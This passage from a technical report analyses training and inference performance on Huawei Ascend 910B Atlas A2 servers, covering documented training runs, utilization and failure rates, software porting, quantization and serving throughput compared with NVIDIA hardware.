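The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For an MoE model, the formula includes only the parameters active for each token.

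Pangu Ultra reached about 43 percent with the division of work described above. Huawei then raised this to just over 52 percent, mainly by merging small operations and running communication and matrix multiplication at the same time.

By the same formula, the team's training run on 13.2 trillion tokens required 6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion, or 1.07 × 10²⁵, operations. A 910B3 at 52 percent of its 313 TFLOPS peak delivers 163 TFLOPS, and 8,192 of them deliver 1.33 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate the run would take about 93 days, compared with 112 days at 43 percent of peak.

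The team doesn't identify the chip variant. The run would take 77 days with the 376-TFLOPS version and 73 days with the 400-TFLOPS version. These estimates leave out interruptions and a few percent of extra arithmetic in the attention layers.

The formula can also estimate training time for small purchases. *MindVL* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for text and images, trained on Ascend NPUs with 447 billion tokens. At an assumed 40 percent MFU, one 910B3 server would need about eight months for this training, and ten servers, the number in the Shenzhen tender, would need 25 days.

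### The documented runs

China Telecom's *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* is the most detailed account from a customer. The company's researchers trained an earlier model on 640 NVIDIA A100s, then moved to an "Atlas 900 A2 cluster" with about 8,000 NPUs for the 115-billion-parameter TeleChat2. The cluster's nodes have the same layout as an A2 server. Two layers of RoCE switches connect them, with enough capacity for every port to run at full speed.

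Liu and colleagues describe the hardware used to train TeleChat3-MoE only as "Ascend". The servers were very likely A2-type machines too, because they exchange expert data over RoCE and the paper cites a Huawei report on the 910B.

In January 2026 the startup Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, announced that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend chips in Atlas 800T A2 servers, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). A notice from MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, credits the 800T A2 only with training the autoregressive part of the model, which also has a diffusion part. GLM-Image was competitive but did not lead its field. On one test of how well images match their descriptions, it scored 84.8 percent and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored 88.6, according to *Refining Words in Pictures*.

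神州鲲泰, a supplier to China Mobile, says it provided more than 400 servers with Kunpeng and Ascend processors for training the carrier's Jiutian language model. At eight NPUs each, that is at least 3,200. The company doesn't name the Atlas 800T A2, and its figures need checking. It claims its liquid cooling saves 7.36 million kilowatt-hours a year for every 100 PFLOPS, but the forty A2 servers needed to supply 100 PFLOPS use about 1.8 million a year at full load.

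CSET lists iFlytek, Baidu and Tencent among the buyers of the 910B. The purchases don't show how large a cluster each company built or what it was used to train.

| Run | Who reports it | NPUs | Model | MFU | Hardware named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 8,192 | 135 billion parameters, dense | 52% | "Ascend", with references to the 800T A2 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | about 6,000 | 718 billion, MoE | 30% | "Ascend", with simulations for the 910B |
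| TeleChat2 | China Telecom | about 8,000 | 115 billion, dense | 34–36% | Atlas 900 A2 cluster |
| TeleChat3-MoE | China Telecom and Huawei | up to 8,192 | 105 billion to 1.1 trillion, MoE | not given | "Ascend", with a reference to the 910B |
| Jiutian | 神州鲲泰 | over 3,200 (inferred) | language model | not given | KunTai servers with Ascend |
| GLM-Image | Z.ai and MindSpore | not given | image generator | not given | Atlas 800T A2 |

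### Why the efficiency figures differ

Pangu Ultra and TeleChat2 are dense models of similar size, so the gap between Pangu Ultra's 52 percent utilization and TeleChat2's 34 percent seems to show how much more Huawei can get from the same hardware than a customer can. Much of the gap comes from pipeline idle time. On 6,144 NPUs, China Telecom's settings give 8 small batches and three blocks of layers per server, so the idle share is 23 percent if each small batch is one sequence. With Pangu Ultra's idle share of 6.8 percent, TeleChat2 would have reached about 41 percent utilization, close to the 43 percent Huawei had before its last round of tuning.

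Huawei's MoE model started much lower, at 18.9 percent on about 4,000 NPUs, and reached 30 percent on about 6,000 after the team reorganized communication and memory use. Huawei had also simulated about 10,000 designs on the 910B to choose a model shape that suited the chip, an advantage that customers who bring an existing MoE design don't have.

TeleChat2 provides the best evidence on scaling. Its MFU was 36.3 percent on 512 NPUs and 34.1 percent on 6,144, so twelve times as many NPUs did about 11.3 times as much work. China Telecom changed the batch size and pipeline settings between the two, so the figures compare clusters tuned for their size. The loss from adding servers was still small, and most of the inefficiency was already present at 64 servers (512 NPUs).

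There is less evidence on the speed of a single server. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Pangu model to shorten its answers, using one node with eight 64 GB 910Bs, PyTorch 2.5.1 and CANN 8.1.RC1. The model's answers to school math problems got shorter, and its accuracy stayed about the same. The experiment shows that the server can handle a small training job with common software, but it didn't measure speed.

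### How the clusters compare with NVIDIA's

None of these teams has published a speed test of the same model in the same number format on both Ascend and NVIDIA hardware. China Telecom used both, but for different models. The comparison therefore has to rely on MFU.

A 910B3 delivers 163 TFLOPS at Pangu Ultra's 52 percent MFU and 107 at TeleChat2's 34 percent. An A100 has almost the same peak, so it would run at about the same speeds at the same MFU. An H100 would match Pangu Ultra at only 16 percent MFU and TeleChat2 at 11 percent, both of which would be very poor for an H100 cluster.

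Slower communication between chips probably widens the gap. Slow links leave chips waiting for data during training, and Western hardware has faster links, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. These waits slow an MoE model more than a dense model divided across chips like Pangu Ultra.

### How often training stops

A cluster with a high MFU can still lose weeks to hardware failures. China Telecom recorded 184 of them while training TeleChat2. The optical modules and cables that connect the servers accounted for 41, the NPUs' high-bandwidth memory for 33, and AI cores and other NPU faults for 8.

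The carrier reports an average of four days between failures and a longest uninterrupted run of 288 hours, or 12 days. The average can't cover all 184 failures, which would take two years at that rate. For 6,144 NPUs of the 910B3 model, the MFU formula gives a training time of about four months, which would mean a failure roughly every 16 hours. The four-day average more likely covers only the failures that stopped training, or only the later part of the run, after the carrier had tightened its inspections.

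China Telecom doesn't give a restart time, but its figures imply an average of less than an hour per failure. The cluster was available more than 99 percent of the time each week, so it lost less than 1.7 hours a week, and it failed once every four days. This estimate doesn't count the time spent repeating work from the last saved copy.

The carrier's engineers still had trouble interpreting error codes and identifying which server had failed first, and they lacked good tools for either task.

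### Moving code from CUDA to CANN

Most AI developers write in PyTorch, which normally calls NVIDIA's CUDA to run each operation. On Ascend, an add-on called torch_npu sends those operations to CANN. As *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains, CANN includes a library of operations, a compiler and HCCL, which handles communication between chips, like NVIDIA's NCCL. Ordinary PyTorch code may need few changes, but code written specifically for CUDA needs a replacement, such as the attention operation Huawei built for Pangu Ultra.

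The other option is to rewrite the training program in MindSpore, as China Telecom did. Huawei's own Pangu team stayed closer to the usual tools by using MindSpeed and NVIDIA's Megatron framework.

A missing operation is the easiest problem to notice, since the program stops or falls back to the CPU. An operation that works but uses the wrong part of the chip is harder to spot. In *AcOrch*, Chen, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on graph data with a 910B and Huawei's MindSporeGL software. In one test, the matrix units were busy only 7.4 percent of the time because they were waiting for the CPU to prepare data. Dividing the work differently among the CPU, vector units and matrix units made training 2.31 times as fast on average. Language models need much less of this preparation, so they should lose much less time to it.

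Numerical drift can take longer to show up. Two chips may add the same numbers in a different order or round them differently, and small errors can build up until the model learns badly. Liu and colleagues check each operation against a more precise CPU calculation, then train a tiny model on one device and add devices and parameters until the results diverge. Before one large run, the first loss value (the measure of the model's error) matched between two hardware platforms, but the backward pass didn't, because the software framework applied weight decay, a routine correction to the parameters, differently on each platform.

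Poor performance may also come from the servers' original settings rather than the customer's code. Ascend NPUs save power by lowering their clock speed when operations are very short. MoE models have many short operations, so the chips slowed down during training. Liu and colleagues changed the firmware and raised throughput by 25 to 30 percent on 4,096 devices. Reserving CPU cores for the training program added another 10 to 15 percent in large clusters, and changing how the servers manage memory access added 3 to 5 percent. A customer who keeps the original settings could lose a third of the cluster's potential speed.

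### DeepSeek's failed run

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use. Huawei sent engineers, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Three unnamed sources told the Financial Times that DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference (insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes the passage).

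The reports don't specify an Ascend model, so DeepSeek may have used 910Bs, newer 910Cs or both. They also don't identify the technical problem. SiliconANGLE (2025) mentions unstable chips, slow links and weaker software only as general criticisms of Ascend.

Huawei doesn't appear to have replied publicly. The closest thing to a reply is the TeleChat3-MoE report from that December, which Huawei engineers co-wrote. It describes training an MoE model with more than a trillion parameters on 8,192 devices, which is strong evidence that Ascend can train large MoE models. The firmware change shows that at least one serious slowdown was Huawei's responsibility to fix.

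But it doesn't show that DeepSeek could have succeeded without Huawei's help. Huawei trained both Pangu models itself, co-wrote the TeleChat3-MoE report and provided engineers for TeleChat2. Every large run described here with detailed engineering results had Huawei's direct help, and even that help wasn't enough for DeepSeek. A buyer planning to train a large model on A2 servers should treat Huawei's engineering support as part of the purchase.

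China Telecom has since moved to newer hardware. In November 2026 it released Xing4.1-Preview, an MoE model with 285 billion parameters that it trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).

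## Running large models on the 800I A2

Training a large model takes hundreds of A2 servers, but a finished model may run on one or two. To work out how many servers are needed, a buyer must check that the model fits in memory and then estimate how many users each server can handle at an acceptable speed.

### Does the model fit?

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, so its weights occupy 671 GB at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter. A server with eight 64 GB NPUs has 512 GB, so running R1 at 8 bits takes two servers.

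| Format | R1's weights (GB) | Servers with 64 GB NPUs | Servers with 32 GB NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,342 | 4 | 8 |
| 8-bit | 671 | 2 | 4 |
| 4-bit | 336 | 1 | 2 |

The table rounds up to powers of two because the software divides a model into equal parts. Three servers with 64 GB NPUs could hold R1's 16-bit weights, but R1 doesn't split evenly over their 24 NPUs. Every 800I A2 entry in *MindIE-LLM 支持模型列表*, the list of models that Huawei's MindIE serving software supports, specifies 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 NPUs.

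The remaining memory has to hold the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for every token of a conversation to avoid recomputing them. This cache can take more memory than the weights. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a Huawei model with 72 billion parameters whose cache takes 197 KB per token in 16-bit form. A conversation of 2,048 tokens needs 0.4 GB, and 456 such conversations at once need 184 GB, two and a half times as much as the model's 8-bit weights.

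DeepSeek's models compress the key-value cache to about 70 KB per token. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, lets the software use 95 percent of each NPU's memory. With that setting, 8-bit R1 on two servers leaves about 19 GB per NPU for the cache and working memory.

Huawei's list gives 16 NPUs for R1, which matches the 8-bit calculation. CTyun also specifies two servers for R1 at 8 bits, and four at 16 bits. Kimi-K2, with about a trillion parameters, needs four servers on Huawei's list, since its 8-bit weights would nearly fill the memory of two. DeepSeek-V3.2 also needs four, although it is about the same size as R1, so parameter count alone doesn't always determine how many servers a model needs.

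The list marks 4-bit weights as supported for R1 but still gives 16 NPUs, so it doesn't confirm that one server is enough. Its individual entries aren't reliable either, since it gives 16 NPUs for Qwen3-Coder-30B but recommends four for another Qwen3 model of the same size.

### INT8 in place of FP8

DeepSeek publishes R1 in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910B can't process directly. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* says the newer 910C also lacks FP8 support and handles only FP16, BF16 and the integer format INT8, but argues that INT8 can be as efficient as native FP8.

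INT8 can lose more accuracy than FP8 because it stores whole numbers that share a scale factor, so one very large value stretches the scale and leaves fewer distinct levels for the rest. FP8 is less affected because each number has its own exponent. Quantization, the conversion to fewer bits, therefore has to smooth out extreme values before rounding to INT8.

An operator first converts R1 from FP8 to BF16 and then to INT8. By CTyun's figures, the files grow from 640 GB to 1.3 TB and then shrink to about 600 GB, so keeping all three versions takes 2.5 TB of disk space. The second conversion takes seven or eight hours, according to a deployment guide from the Ascend model-sharing site Modelers, which also links to a finished INT8 version.

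Huawei found that quantizing its Pangu model to 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8) lowered its scores on four tests by 0.4 to 0.8 points. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8), scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points, with the largest drop in coding. DeepSeek's models may lose a different amount, so a buyer who chooses 4-bit weights to use one fewer server should test the results.

AISBench tested whether R1 keeps its mathematical accuracy on the 800I A2, running the W8A8 version with MindIE on two servers with 64 GB NPUs. The targets were to score within one question of DeepSeek's published 79.8 percent on AIME 2024 and within half a point of its 97.3 percent on MATH-500. R1 met both, scoring 80.0 percent on AIME 2024 (24 of 30 questions) and 97.6 percent on MATH-500 (488 of 500).

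This is good evidence that the conversion and the software work. It can't rule out a small loss in accuracy, because one AIME question is worth 3.3 points and AISBench reported only a single run with random sampling off. DeepSeek averaged 4 to 64 runs with sampling on. AISBench didn't report speed.

### Two speed limits

A server handles each request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. With a single user, it has to fetch all the weights for each token, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory.

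This gives a simple ceiling for one user of a dense model:

maximum tokens per second = total memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

For a model with 70 billion parameters, storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves their size to 70 GB and so doubles the limit on tokens per second. An A2 server can then produce at most 183 tokens per second if each NPU has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, or 91 if each has 0.8 TB/s. An H20 server can produce at most 457.

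Batching changes this comparison, because the server can fetch a weight once and use it for many users. Adding users raises throughput with almost no added time until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 294.9 TFLOPS for the 910B's matrix units and 1.6 TB/s for its memory, or 184 operations per byte. With 16-bit weights, each byte fetched is used for one operation per user, so arithmetic and fetching take equal time at about 184 users.

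The H20 reaches that point with far fewer users, 37 in 8-bit work. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that the H20 can do 74 operations per byte read from memory at that precision, and each byte requires two operations per user. The 910B's threshold would stay at 184 users if the chip doubles its speed at 8 bits, as NVIDIA's chips do.

The H20's advantage therefore shrinks as more people use the server. Suppose 184 users each have 2,048 tokens of context on the 70-billion-parameter model. At each step, the A2 server takes 5.5 milliseconds for the weights and 9.6 to read the users' KV caches. The H20 server takes 10.9 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 3.9 for the caches. In theory, both servers therefore take about 15 milliseconds per step. Longer conversations favor the H20, while long prompts with short answers favor the A2, which has twice the arithmetic speed.

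### Measured speed

*Pangu Pro MoE* has the most useful measurements from the 800I A2. Huawei tested W8A8 versions of two dense models and its own MoE model, which uses 16 billion of its 72 billion parameters for each token. Each model ran on four NPUs for decode. The last column assumes that each server runs two copies of the model.

| Model | Users per copy | Time per token (ms) | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per NPU | Tokens/s per server |
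|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B dense | 1 | 26.9 | 37 | 9 | 74 |
| 72B dense | 228 | 97.7 | 10 | 583 | 4,664 |
| 32B dense | 336 | 86.3 | 12 | 973 | 7,784 |
| 72B MoE | 456 | 99.3 | 10 | 1,148 | 9,184 |
| 72B MoE, speculative decoding | 584 | 95.6 | 10 | 1,528 | 12,224 |

The limit for the large batches was 100 milliseconds per token. In speculative decoding, a small extra module guesses upcoming tokens and the main model checks them together. Huawei's figure assumes a high share of the guesses are right, so it is a best case.

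The dense 72B model generated 37 tokens per second for a single user, 42 percent of the 89 tokens per second that the memory bandwidth of four NPUs allows. With 228 users, total output was 63 times as high, and each user waited less than four times as long for a token.

The single-user times also help show which figure for the server's memory bandwidth is right, Servermall's 0.8 TB/s or CSET's 1.6 TB/s. Going from the 32B to the 72B model added about 10 GB of weights per NPU and 10.6 milliseconds per token, which implies a reading speed of 0.94 TB/s. That is very hard to explain if the memory's maximum is 0.8 TB/s. The prefill test fitted 72 GB of weights onto two NPUs, so these were the 64 GB version, and CSET's figure is very likely right for that version.

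A buyer who considers only output speed will buy too few servers, because reading prompts also takes NPU time. The dense 72B model read prompts at 1,596 tokens per second per NPU, so a 2,048-token prompt occupies one NPU for 1.28 seconds. A 500-token answer takes another 0.86 seconds of NPU time at full batch. One server can therefore handle about 3.7 such requests per second, compared with 9.3 if prompt reading is ignored.

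### How it compares with NVIDIA's servers

Huawei didn't run these models on NVIDIA hardware, so any comparison has to use separate tests. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists 11,082 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 70B on eight H100s in FP8, with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At the rates Huawei measured for its dense 72B model, an 800I A2 would produce about 3,400 tokens per second on the same workload.

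The threefold gap may somewhat overstate the H100's advantage, because Huawei kept to a latency limit and the H100 table doesn't give one. But the gap roughly fits the specifications, since the H100 has about three times the arithmetic speed and twice the memory bandwidth.

An A2 NPU would probably deliver no more than half the throughput of an H800 on DeepSeek's large MoE models. The best evidence comes from the 910C. The CloudMatrix384 paper reports 1,943 tokens per second per 910C in decode, slightly more than the 1,850 per GPU that DeepSeek achieved on the H800. But a 910C has two dies, so each die produces about 970. The A2's 910B is similar to one of those dies and has much slower links to other servers.

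### Serving software and signs of a bad setup

Operators can serve models with MindIE or with vLLM, an open-source program that runs on Ascend through the vLLM-Ascend plug-in. The MindIE Turbo add-on brings some of Huawei's optimizations to vLLM. In one user's test, *Benchmark environment*, it raised the speed of Qwen3-32B on four NPUs from 8 to 18 tokens per second. If those were 64 GB 910Bs, even the faster result is less than a fifth of the speed their memory bandwidth allows at 16-bit precision.

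Huawei says in its tuning guide for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 800I A2 that the servers need faster inference "to remain competitive" (Huawei). The guide relies partly on perf, a tool for finding slow CPU code, which suggests that the Kunpeng processors sometimes can't send work to the NPUs fast enough.

Newer models can take much more effort to run. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* describes an attempt to serve two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one node with sixteen 64 GB NPUs. The node wasn't an 800I A2, but it ran the vLLM-Ascend plug-in, which needed twelve patches for these models. One of the bugs corrupted the output without causing a crash, so a buyer could easily miss it.

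NPU faults also stopped the service under sustained load, so a separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Throughput peaked at about four streams of requests, and with six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. Each stream must have carried many requests, because six streams left dozens of requests waiting, so these stream counts aren't directly comparable with Huawei's batches of several hundred users. The models in the study were also difficult to run, and a dense 70B model should cause less trouble.

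A very low speed suggests that something is wrong. In *Question about vllm-ascend performance on server with 8×910B3*, a user reports about 10 tokens per second from a whole server. The reply suggests newer software, a larger batch and splitting the model across all the NPUs.

If a model running on several servers won't start or stops suddenly, the network between the NPUs is a likely cause. Huawei's *多机无法拉起DeepSeek-R1模型,服务器NPU通信问题* (2025) recommends checking for an active firewall, a network link that is down, a missing NPU address, or an encryption setting that is enabled on only some NPUs.

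Sample settings can also limit what a server can do. CTyun's configuration for R1 on four servers allows only eight conversations at a time and 4,096 tokens in each, including the prompt. R1 often reasons for longer than that, so it would stop before reaching an answer. AISBench allowed 32,768 tokens. CTyun also recommends ordinary memory of 1.3 times each server's share of the weights, or about 390 GB per server for 8-bit R1 on two servers. Servermall's configuration has 512 GB, which is enough but doesn't leave much to spare.

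### The 2025 DeepSeek deployments and newer models

Many of these guides date from the rush to deploy DeepSeek in early 2025. Huawei's Ascend community site offered DeepSeek's models from February 4, about two weeks after R1's release, according to Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's *Deploy DeepSeek‑V3 on Ascend*. CTyun's R1 guide lists 910B servers for rent in ten resource pools, from Shanghai to Shenyang.

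A "DeepSeek deployment" from this period may be much smaller than the name suggests. Another guide from CTyun covers running DeepSeek on a single 800T A2, the training server, with at least four NPUs. Four NPUs can't hold R1 even at 4 bits, so the guide must allow for one of DeepSeek's distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate R1. Huawei's list recommends two NPUs for the 7-billion-parameter version and eight for the 70-billion one. An announcement that doesn't give the parameter count reveals little about how much hardware is in use.

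Support for 2026 models is much more limited. As of July 2026, Huawei's list of models supported by MindIE included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, both from late 2025, but not DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.5 or GLM-5. vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V3.1* still gives instructions for two A2 servers. SGLang, another open-source serving program, publishes tuned settings for running R1 on the newer 800I A3.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the most promising of the new models for an A2 owner because its 8-bit version is about 300 GB and would fit in one server with 64 GB NPUs. In the field study, vLLM-Ascend ran it after patching, but on a different machine. A buyer who wants a 2026 model should ask the seller to run it on an 800I A2 with realistic traffic before paying.
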